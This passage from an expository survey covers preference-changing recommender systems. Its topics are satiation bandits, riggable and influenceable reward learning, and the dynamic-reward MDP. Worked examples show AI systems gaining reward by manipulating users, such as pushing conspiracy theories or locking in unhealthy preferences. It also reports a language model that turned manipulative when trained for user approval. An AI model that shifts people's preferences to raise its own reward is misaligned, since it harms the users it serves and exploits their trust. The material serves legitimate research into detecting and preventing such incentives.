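Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, use repetition to separate change from noise. They built profiles of 200 users from more than a million social media events, nearly 64% of which were skips. A skip may mean that someone dislikes a post or is just busy, so the researchers ignored single skips and treated an isolated contradiction as noise. They required about 20 explicit actions, such as likes, to infer a lasting preference, and only about three to infer a short-term interest. Requiring repetition is a sensible way to filter out accidents, but it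 doesn't solve the problem of boredom, which also produces a run of skips.

### Letting rewards fall and recover

Other algorithms model boredom directly. They extend the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of repeated choice between options whose rewards are unknown. In the basic version, each option's average reward stays the same however often the system chooses it. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let the reward fall with use and recover with rest. Leaving out random noise, each song has a level of satiation, s, that changes as follows:

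next s = q × (s + 1) if the app plays the song

next s = q × s if it does not

reward from a play = b − λs

Here b is the reward from a fresh song, λ is how strongly satiation reduces it, and q is the fraction of satiation that carries over to the next step. Suppose b and λ are both 3 and q is 0.5 for every song. If the app repeats one song, the rewards are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and they keep falling towards zero. If it alternates between two songs, the reward settles at 2 per play. If it rotates through three, the reward settles at about 2.57.

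Cycling through the songs in order is the best policy when they all have the same b, λ and q. Any two plays of the same song reduce the total reward by λqᵈ, where d is the number of steps between them. The loss is smallest when plays of the same song are as far apart as possible, and cycling achieves this. A *greedy* app, which always plays whatever is most rewarding at that moment, also cycles, so it doesn't need the values of λ or q.

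When songs differ, the greedy policy can fail. Suppose one song is worth 1.75 when fresh and another is worth 1, with λ at 1 and q at 0.5. Over three plays, a greedy app plays the better song twice, after which either song is worth 1, for a total of 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing the weaker song second lets the better one recover, and gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. Finding the best order for a long sequence takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find it for 30 plays with five options, but planning up to 15 plays at a time took less than 2 seconds and gave nearly the same reward.

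When λ and q are unknown, the paper's algorithm, *Explore-Estimate-Plan*, estimates them by playing each song many times in a row and measuring how the reward falls. It then plans w plays at a time. Out of T plays, it uses about T^(2/3) to explore, or 100 out of 1,000. With K songs, its total loss compared with the best w-play schedules grows no faster than √K × T^(2/3) × log T, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero as T grows. But each of those schedules starts from the boredom the algorithm has already caused, so the guarantee doesn't cover the lasting effects of boring the listener earlier.

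The algorithm also can't distinguish temporary boredom from a permanent loss of interest, since both could produce the same data over consecutive plays. It estimates q entirely from those plays and uses it for both how satiation builds up and how it fades, so it predicts that the listener will recover without any data on recovery. A pause would reveal the difference, but the exploration phase doesn't include one after a song's run of plays has begun.

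Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues make fewer assumptions about recovery in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2022). In their model, a song's reward depends on how many times in a row the listener has just heard it or, if they have stopped, how long ago. The reward can rise and then fall during a break, so the model can represent a song that someone enjoys once a week.

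This flexibility makes planning harder. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The greedy policy can also do very badly. If song A is worth 1 after any break but 0.01 when repeated, and song B is always worth 0, a greedy app plays A forever and averages little more than 0.01, while alternating between the two songs averages 0.5.

A repeating cycle can come close to the best sequence. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, some cycle of d plays has an average reward within (K + 2)/d of the best possible, where K is the number of songs. For ten songs and a cycle of 100 plays, the gap is at most 0.12. Over T plays, the paper's learning algorithm falls short of the best possible sequence by a total reward that grows roughly as K × T^(3/4).

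However, the model has a short memory. It assigns the same state to someone who has heard a song forty times in a row and then one other song as to someone who has heard it once and then the other song. After heavy use, the model can't distinguish a brief interruption from a real rest.

Neither bandit model allows a song to become more rewarding over consecutive plays, so neither can represent a habit or the rise in interest that Sguerra and colleagues found over the first dozen plays. Liu and colleagues suggest future work on brand loyalty, where rewards increase with use. A model that included it would still have to distinguish enjoying the product more from merely feeling a stronger pull towards it.

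## When changing the person earns the system more reward

A reward model can misjudge what people want even when the system only observes them. If the system's actions also affect what people want, it can go wrong even with a perfectly accurate reward model, because it can earn more reward either by giving people what they already want or by changing them to want something easier to provide. Whether changing them earns more reward depends mainly on how far ahead the system plans and whose preferences are used to score each step.

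### Choosing what to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who is torn between banking and medicine and will accept the advice of whichever parent they ask. Success comes more easily in banking, so that career gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the child knows that their mother would say banking and their father medicine, the child gets more reward by asking their mother. But the choice of parent determines the answer, so the child hasn't learned which career is right for them.

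The paper calls a learning process like this *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, the agent's policy, π, makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with:

E[R learned | π] is the same for every π

Rigging can lead an agent to do things that are worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 and asking the father doesn't reduce it. Asking the father is then better for both a future banker (10 against 9) and a future doctor (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because that leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1 as a doctor.

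Even an unriggable process can leave room for manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the sides. Whether or not it presses the switch, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But if it presses the switch, it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

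Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, μ, which the agent cannot choose:

P(R | history) = sum over every μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is correct in that environment. This is true for the child if the parents always agree, but if they might disagree, the right career depends on which parent the child asks.

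Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had already analysed a similar problem under the name *feedback tampering*. If a system keeps learning from someone while it pursues reward, it can gain by manipulating that person's feedback.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem, even though the system can't alter what the person wanted before it acted. To see why, we need a model in which the person can change.

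### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues provide one by extending the Markov decision process. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, keeps the set of actions, A, and the set of states, S, which now describe only the world outside the person. The other three parts allow the person to change:

- A set of preference states, Θ. A preference state, θ, is everything in a person at a given time that fixes how they evaluate outcomes, including their beliefs and emotions.
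- A transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- A reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each preference state.

An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with only one θ. With several, the same step can have several scores, including scores from preference states the person isn't in at the time. This matches how people think, since someone who is sober can have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk.

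The model does not specify which changes in a person count as changes in θ. Carroll and colleagues doubt that satiation should count, since someone who refuses breakfast right after eating it hasn't developed new tastes, and they have similar doubts about changes of belief. But current methods of learning rewards don't separate satiation and beliefs from preferences, so a learned reward function may change when any of the three does.

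In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is in the *influenced* state if the system showed them and in his *natural* state if it did nothing. The scores are as follows.

| Bob's preference state | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, but once influenced he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. The policy that best satisfies his natural preferences is to always do nothing, and the one that best satisfies his influenced preferences is to always show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if, as here, no single policy is optimal by the standards of every preference state the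 person could reach.

To measure influence, the paper compares each policy with an inactive one, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if it alters the probabilities of the preference states they pass through:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person. This is broader than the everyday meaning of an incentive. For example, if an objective rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to shift people's tastes, the objective would still create an influence incentive. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an incentive exists if the system could gain by controlling the person's preferences directly. The broad definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to people, but less useful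 for judging whether a system is exploiting them.

### Why influencing Bob pays

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. This objective is called *real-time reward*:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

If Bob starts in his natural state, the first conspiracy theory scores −100. He is then in the influenced state, so each later one scores 100.

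| Horizon | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob earns the system more reward once it plans at least three steps ahead. The system's estimate of his preferences is correct at every step. He does dislike the first conspiracy theory and welcome the rest, so measuring his preferences better wouldn't remove the incentive to influence him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

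Anyone who concludes from the scores that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and that the system should make him one, is assuming that a score of 100 from the influenced Bob means the same as a score of 100 from the natural Bob, and that the scores of different selves can be added up. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

Another reply is that if the natural Bob objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have given the first step a far lower score. To prevent influence over 100 steps, he would have to score it below −8,900, and lower still for a longer horizon. But if he could adjust his scores to get the outcome he wanted, the influenced Bob could raise his own in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

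A further example gives a stronger reason to doubt real-time reward. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 once influenced. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, so there is no ambiguity about which action is better. But over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. As with the child who pays to ask the mother, the system chooses an action that ranks lower by every relevant standard because that action changes which standard applies.

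Influencing people may sometimes be acceptable. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She objects to the nudge while tired but welcomes it once she has more energy. The numbers are exactly the same as in Bob's case, but many people would be happier about the nudge than about the conspiracy theories. If they are right to treat the cases differently, the reason must be something the DR-MDP leaves out, such as how the change came about.

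### Scoring by the preferences someone started with

The obvious alternative is *initial reward*, which scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because every conspiracy theory then scores −100. On one reading, engineers use reward models in much this way, first learning what people want and then training a system to provide it over a long interaction. Everitt and colleagues proposed a similar method to stop systems from benefiting from tampering with a person's preferences.

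But suppose Bob is already in the influenced state when the system learns his preferences. Every conspiracy theory now scores 100, so the system keeps showing them. If it did nothing, Bob would return to his natural state after one step. If he returned there by chance, the system would show him more conspiracy theories to put him back in the influenced state, even though he would then score them at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because while the system keeps him in the influenced state, he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

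In a more realistic case, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimises those preferences over many conversations may encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. This is a serious defect, since people often go to therapy to change.

Maximizing initial reward can also lead a system to push people away from the preferences this objective is meant to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score it at −10 per step. The best policy by his initial preferences is still to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. After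 fifty steps, his total reward by his later preferences would be roughly −500, and lowering the −10 could make that total arbitrarily bad.

The assistant gains nothing here from the change in Derek's preferences. The change is a side effect of giving him what he wanted, so ignoring his later preferences doesn't prevent it. Initial reward therefore fails Derek, although it protects the natural Bob. Real-time reward would leave Derek alone, but it fails Bob. Carroll and colleagues also find problems with the six other objectives they compare.

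### Why longer horizons favour influence

Bob's case is an example of a more general result. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a finite DR-MDP with two preference states, which we can call *old* and *new*. The person starts in the old state and moves to the new one only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach. They can't move back, and nothing happens by chance. Let r be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run:

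r(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows, of (total real-time reward over h steps) / h

when the system follows policy π from state s and preference state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state just after the person changes. The theorem says that if some policy π and some positive number ε satisfy

r(π, s*, new) − max r(π′, s₀, old) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never changes the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if the changed person can go on giving a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing them.

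The reason is that the cost of changing someone is limited, while the benefit keeps growing. Over H steps, the advantage of changing the person is at least

εH − C

where C is a fixed number that covers the cost of bringing about the change. However large C is, εH eventually exceeds it. Bob's case doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same. Influencing him earns 90H − 200 more than doing nothing, which is positive from the third step. If the influenced Bob gave a score of only 11 per step, just one point more than the natural Bob gives for being left alone, influence would still pay from the 112th step.

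Giving less weight to later steps works much like shortening the horizon. If Bob's case went on forever, influencing him would earn the system more reward only if each step counted more than 55% as much as the one before.

Adaptation can prevent the theorem's condition from holding. In the reference-level model, suppose a system that provides 10 persuades someone to lower their standard from 10 to 8. With α at 0.5, the person gains satisfaction of 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on as their standard rises back toward 10, for a total of 4. Their long-run average satisfaction stays the same, so if persuading them reduces the system's reward by more than 4, the system ends up with less reward at any horizon. But a system that could lower the standard by another 2 every period would bring satisfaction close to 4 and hold it there while still providing 10.

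The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad. A tutor whose pupil comes to love mathematics may satisfy the same condition, because the pupil will enjoy years of lessons that they would once have hated. The theorem also covers only a simple class of cases, and it doesn't establish how long the horizon must be before influencing the person earns the system more reward.

### Why short horizons can favour it too

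Before this work, some researchers argued that systems should plan only one step ahead, so that they couldn't benefit from a change in the person. Others had examples in which even such a system would influence people.

Clickbait is an example of the second kind. It attracts more attention than news, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less attentive afterward. Suppose a trusting user gives news a score of 5 and clickbait 7. After clickbait, they are disillusioned and give news 1 and clickbait 0, though one round of news restores their trust. A system that maximizes only the next score shows clickbait when the user is trusting and news when they are disillusioned. It earns 7 + 1 + 7 + 1 and so on, or 40 over ten steps.

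A system that plans all ten steps shows news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 52. It switches to clickbait at the last step because the user's loss of trust comes after the ten steps are over. Lengthening the horizon removes most of the clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They identify three effects that a longer horizon can have:

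- It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps to carry out.
- It gives the system more time to recover the cost of influencing someone.
- It brings later harm into the calculation, provided that the harm eventually lowers the reward.

The first two effects favour influence and the third discourages it, so the result depends on the case. In one of the paper's examples, the system can't influence the person within one step. Influence is possible but not optimal at horizons of 2 to 5 steps. It is optimal from 6 to 15 steps but not at 16, because the influenced person's scores fall by one point each step. The paper also constructs a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one, though it calls such a case unlikely in practice.

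A single system may also be able to influence people in several ways. An engineer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might give the system time to make people addicted. No horizon is safe in general, but changing it can still be worthwhile when the main danger is known.

### Why adding preferences to the state doesn't settle it

Including Bob's preferences in the state and using a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) would turn his case into an ordinary Markov decision process. But somebody would still have to choose the reward for each step. When the system shows Bob his first conspiracy theory, he moves from the natural state to the influenced state, so the reward for that step could be −100 or 100. The table shows what happens over three steps under three choices of reward, with the same states and the same facts about Bob.

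| Whose preferences score each step | First conspiracy theory | Later ones | Best policy over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's just before the step | −100 | 100 each | Always show them (total 100) |
| Bob's just after the step | 100 | 100 each | Always show them (total 300) |
| Bob's at the very start | −100 | −100 each | Always do nothing (total 30) |

The first choice is real-time reward and the third is initial reward. The second is the most dangerous of the three for Bob, because influencing him earns the system more reward even when it plans only one step ahead.

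Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP, if necessary by including the whole history in the state and giving all the reward at the end. The ordinary framework can therefore represent any choice of whose evaluation counts, but someone has to make that choice first. The advantage of the DR-MDP is that it keeps the evaluations separate until then.

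### From an incentive to a trained system

The theory assumes that we know every reward function a person could come to have, and how each action would move them from one to another. In practice, engineers would have to learn this from limited data. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their case, because choosing between Bob's two selves would remain difficult even with complete knowledge of both. They are right about the choice of objective, but anyone who wanted to measure influence incentives in a real product would first need a good model of how its users change, and the paper's examples are too simple to provide one.

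The inactive policy is another weak point. A personal trainer can leave someone alone, but a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing news as inaction, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing news would count as the influence. Taking the app away would give a third baseline, since people would spend the time on something else that might also change them.

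The model also can't directly represent meta-preferences. Each reward function scores what happens in the world, but not the person's change from one preference state to another. Bob can object to conspiracy theories, but he can't say that he would accept the same change of mind if it came from reading good evidence. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly, which would help distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

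An influence incentive is a property of an objective's optimal policies, but trained systems are rarely optimal. A system may never learn to influence people for more reward, particularly if doing so takes many steps and lowers reward at first. A badly trained system can also change people's preferences even when this doesn't increase its reward.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks could improve its score by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change in a system's data *auto-induced distributional shift* when the system's own behaviour causes it. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner doesn't act on it, and warn that changing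 the algorithm or the training method can cause the learner to start doing so.

Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen with a recommender that seems unable to plan. Suppose it picks one video at a time, always the one predicted to lead to the most watch time over the whole session. Engineers release it, record what users do, retrain the predictor on those records and repeat. Each new version picks the best video given how the previous version would have continued the session. Repeating this is a standard way to compute the best long-term policy, so if the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up choosing as though it had planned the whole session. It is uncertain how far this goes in practice, because real predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and companies filter the results.

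There is some direct evidence that a model can learn to influence people in ways that earn it more reward. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described a safety-trained language model that became manipulative in rare cases after further training to earn a thumbs-up from users.

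## Recommender systems and the tastes of their users

A recommender can change what people like even if the change doesn't help it meet its objective. Watching a video may alter someone's taste. Their next click then reflects the altered taste, and the system uses that click to choose the next video. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that someone who keeps choosing the same kind of content may have liked it from the start or come to like it by seeing so much of it. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this loop, which predict different outcomes. Experiments have found clear effects on what people see and choose, but much less evidence of a change in what they want.

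### Once round the loop

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) represent a user's taste as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content. A user who likes sport rates a sports programme highly after watching it, though ratings include some random noise. In their running example, a user called Alice doesn't care for sport at first.

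Suppose Alice's true liking is 0.2 for sport and 0.6 for music, but the app estimates 0.6 and 0.3, so it shows her a programme that is all sport. She rates it 0.2, and the app moves its estimate for sport halfway towards her rating. Watching the programme also moves Alice's taste a tenth of the way towards it, so her liking for sport rises to 0.28 and her liking for music falls to 0.54. The app then picks another programme using its new estimate.

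| Sports programmes watched | Latest rating | App's estimate for sport | True liking for sport | True liking for music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

After four programmes Alice really prefers sport. The app ranked her tastes wrongly at first, and its ranking is now right because it changed her tastes before it had finished correcting its mistake. Its estimate for music stays at 0.3 throughout, since it never shows her any. An engineer who tested the app now would find that it ranked her tastes correctly, but she would still prefer music if the app had started with music.

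### Three ways that exposure might change taste

The example uses the simplest of three rules that Curmei and colleagues take from psychology. If π is the user's taste, v is the item and γ is the strength of the effect, *mere exposure* moves taste a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the app shows:

next π = π + γ(v − π)

In one experiment they cite, people saw pictures of made-up products, and each extra exposure to a product's proportions raised their rating of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Such results support the assumption that Alice's liking for sport grows. They don't show that her liking for music would fall, which the formula also assumes.

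The second rule represents *operant conditioning*, in which people do more of what turns out better than they expected. The expected rating is an average of the user's past ratings that gives recent ones more weight:

surprise = arctan(rating − expected rating)

next π = π + γ × |surprise| × (±v − π)

The sign in front of v is plus after a pleasant surprise and minus after a disappointment, and the arctan limits the effect of very large surprises. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the rating from the expectation, which contradicts the paper's description.) Suppose Alice's liking for sport is 0.2 and she rates a sports programme 0.2. Her liking falls to about 0.17 if she expected 0.5 and rises to about 0.22 if she expected 0.

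The rule for *hedonic adaptation* returns taste to a fixed baseline:

next π = π + γ(baseline − π)

The item, v, doesn't appear in this formula, so Alice's taste changes in the same way whether she watches sport, music or nothing. In the reference-level model, by contrast, people adapt to what they get. The formula also fits poorly with some of the evidence the paper cites for it. For example, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, presumably because they were listening to it.

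In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, the three rules produced very different behaviour. Under mere exposure, a user who kept getting the same item ended up with a taste that matched it. The same happened with a greedy recommender. Random recommendations left the user with no strong tastes. With a *softmax* recommender, which picks at random but favours items with high predicted ratings, the user's taste wandered around the catalogue.

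Operant conditioning made the user's interests rise and fall in cycles. At first the user enjoys an item more than expected, so their liking for it grows and a greedy recommender shows it again. Expectations then catch up, and a slightly worse experience disappoints the user. Their liking falls but their expectations drop slowly, so each further showing disappoints them again, until they have almost no interest in anything. Once expectations are low enough, a different kind of content can pleasantly surprise them, and the cycle starts again.

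Adaptation alone brought the user's taste back to the baseline under every recommender. Combined with either of the other rules, it kept taste closer to the baseline but did not stop the wandering or the swings.

The patterns were much the same when the recommender was given the user's exact taste, so they don't come from errors in its estimates. But Curmei and colleagues did not test the rules on data from a real service. They also found no reports of such swings in the psychological literature, which may mean the conditioning rule is wrong.

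### Steering that looks like good service

Companies often judge a recommender by engagement, which here means the average rating, and diversity, which means how evenly a user's consumption is spread over the catalogue. If tastes never change, the softmax recommender gives the most diversity possible for its level of engagement. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that beats it on both measures when tastes do change.

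The *persistent* recommender considers only items in the direction its estimate of the user's taste last moved and, like softmax, favours those with high predicted ratings. Under mere exposure, this keeps the user's taste moving in the same direction, and in the simulation the taste moved in circles around the catalogue. A listener might go from jazz to metal to folk, rating each highly because their taste had already shifted towards it. They would appear from the log to be an enthusiastic listener with broad interests, although at any moment the app was withholding half the catalogue to keep their taste moving.

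When the user's tastes were fixed, the persistent recommender did worse than softmax, so its advantage came entirely from changing the user. The simulation used only two features and moved the user's taste a tenth of the way towards every item, which is probably much faster than real tastes change. Still, a company that compared the two systems only on engagement and diversity would choose the one that steers its users more, and might never notice the steering.

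### Do tastes grow without limit?

Other models predict that the loop makes tastes ever more extreme. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item as a number, which can be any positive or negative value. The logistic function converts this number into the probability of a click. In their simulation, a click raises interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. At an interest of 2, the user clicks 88% of the time, so interest rises by 0.76δ on average with each showing. At −2, it falls by the same amount on average. The further interest is from zero, the faster it moves away from zero on average.

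The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually pass any limit, and that under stronger conditions it never comes back. A greedy recommender that knew the user's interests exactly produced this effect faster than ones that had to learn by trial and error, and random recommendations were slowest. The proposed remedy is to keep adding new items, so that the system never has to show any of them indefinitely.

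The paper also states that interest in every simulated item runs away permanently. That can't be right, because the researchers drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, clicking on an item lowers interest and ignoring it raises interest, so interest keeps returning towards zero. Interest can run away permanently only if getting something makes people want it more. Boredom, which the rebounding-bandit models represent, makes them want it less.

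Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. In their own model, the system gives each item a score based on its features and predicts the chance that the user will like it. The user always likes items with positive scores a little more than predicted, and items with negative scores a little less.

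If the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will like a video, the true chance is 79% at a moderate sensitivity setting. Once the system learns to predict 79%, the true chance has risen to about 85%. The prediction never catches up with the true chance, and Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's estimate of the user's taste grows stronger at every step. In their simulations, users ended up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest.

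Curmei and colleagues criticise this model because it lets the system's estimate of a user's taste directly affect the user's true taste. If an engineer edited the estimate, the simulated user's taste would change at once, even for videos they had never seen. Real users can only respond to what the app shows them.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule with the same kind of reinforcement but reach a different result. They represent the user's taste, p, and each item, q, as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for the item, p·q, runs from −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions to 1 for arrows that point the same way. After each recommendation,

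next p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how easily the user changes. People move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. The table shows what happens when the app keeps recommending one item for which the user starts with an affinity of 0.5, with η at 0.1. The last column applies the same rule without the rescaling.

| Recommendations | Affinity with rescaling | Affinity without rescaling |
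|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 0.995 | 8.7 |

The disagreement comes mainly from whether the model limits how strong a taste can be. All three papers assume that liking something leads to liking it more. Jiang et al. and Kalimeris et al. let the strength accumulate, while Dean and Morgenstern fix the total, so that more interest in one thing means less in others. A fixed total makes sense if people have limited time and attention, but none of the three papers tests the assumption on people.

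Curmei and colleagues call unlimited interest implausible. This is slightly unfair to Jiang and colleagues, because in their simulation it only means that the chance of a click approaches 100%, although a user who clicks on every sports video forever is not very plausible either. Jiang and colleagues also show that their results extend to interest with upper and lower limits.

Tastes can become less varied even when their strength is limited. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user's taste eventually matches the recommended item exactly, as long as the user likes that item at least slightly to begin with. High ratings are therefore easy to get and are weak evidence that the app chose well. If the app gives each user the item in its catalogue closest to their taste, people with similar tastes all converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*.

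They also show how an app could avoid shifting a listener's taste. If that taste lies midway between two fairly similar kinds of song, playing only one kind draws the listener towards it, while an even random mix keeps their taste near where it started. The proof requires a catalogue with suitable items on either side of the listener's taste and a listener who becomes less impressionable over time. An app that knew the listener's starting taste could work out the mix in advance. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) explores another option, which is to predict unwanted shifts and penalise the system for causing them.

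### What people see and what they choose

A recommender can affect what people choose without changing their tastes, because they can only choose from what it offers. The best evidence of a change in taste would come from giving different people different recommendations for a while, then offering them all the same options and comparing their choices.

Automated audits show why researchers need to measure what users are shown separately from what they choose. Programs that follow every recommendation often end up at increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content, yet records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as links on other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West offer an explanation based on a simulation. Most users get little value from extreme content, so they rarely choose it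 when it appears, and the recommender may then learn to show less of it, an effect that an audit program misses if it clicks on everything.

Kalimeris and colleagues tested reduced exposure in a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with 37,000 users in each group. The users had been getting a lot of videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For one group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. If repeated exposure had made these users much keener on the videos, we would expect interactions to fall. But the trial did not measure taste directly, and the users may simply have liked the replacements.

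In 2025 Smitha Milli and colleagues published an audit of Twitter that compared its engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have given people more posts that agreed with their own side. The audit supports the view that engagement is a poor measure of what people want. It can't show whether the feed had changed what they wanted, because the researchers asked people about the posts in their feeds at the time and did not track their tastes over time.

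The most controlled evidence on choice comes from four experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025). The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the four experiments had 8,883 participants.

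The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Random picking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the difference in the videos offered is enough to explain the result. People also had some preference of their own, since under both kinds of recommendation they chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by chance.

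In one comparison that comes close to the same-options test, moderates first watched either a liberal or a conservative video, chosen at random. This video had no detectable effect on how often they chose liberal videos afterward when their recommendations were evenly split, but it had a large effect when the recommendations were slanted. The first video therefore seems to have affected later choices by changing the options rather than the viewers' tastes, though a few minutes of viewing is a very weak test of what months might do.

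### Predicted ratings that change reported ones

Recommenders can also influence how much people say they liked something. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review a series of experiments in which they showed people predicted ratings that they had secretly raised or lowered. The first paper in the series, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reported three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes. Later experiments used songs and jokes. Raising the displayed prediction by one star on a five-star scale raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average.

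The effect appeared even when people gave their rating immediately after watching, so hazy memories can't explain all of it. When participants could name their own price for songs, an extra star in the displayed rating raised their offers by almost 20%, even if they had to listen to a sample first. The effect therefore isn't limited to how people use the stars. But someone might enjoy a song no more than before and still treat the predicted rating as a sign that it is good. The experiments measured only immediate effects, so they can't show whether any extra liking lasted.

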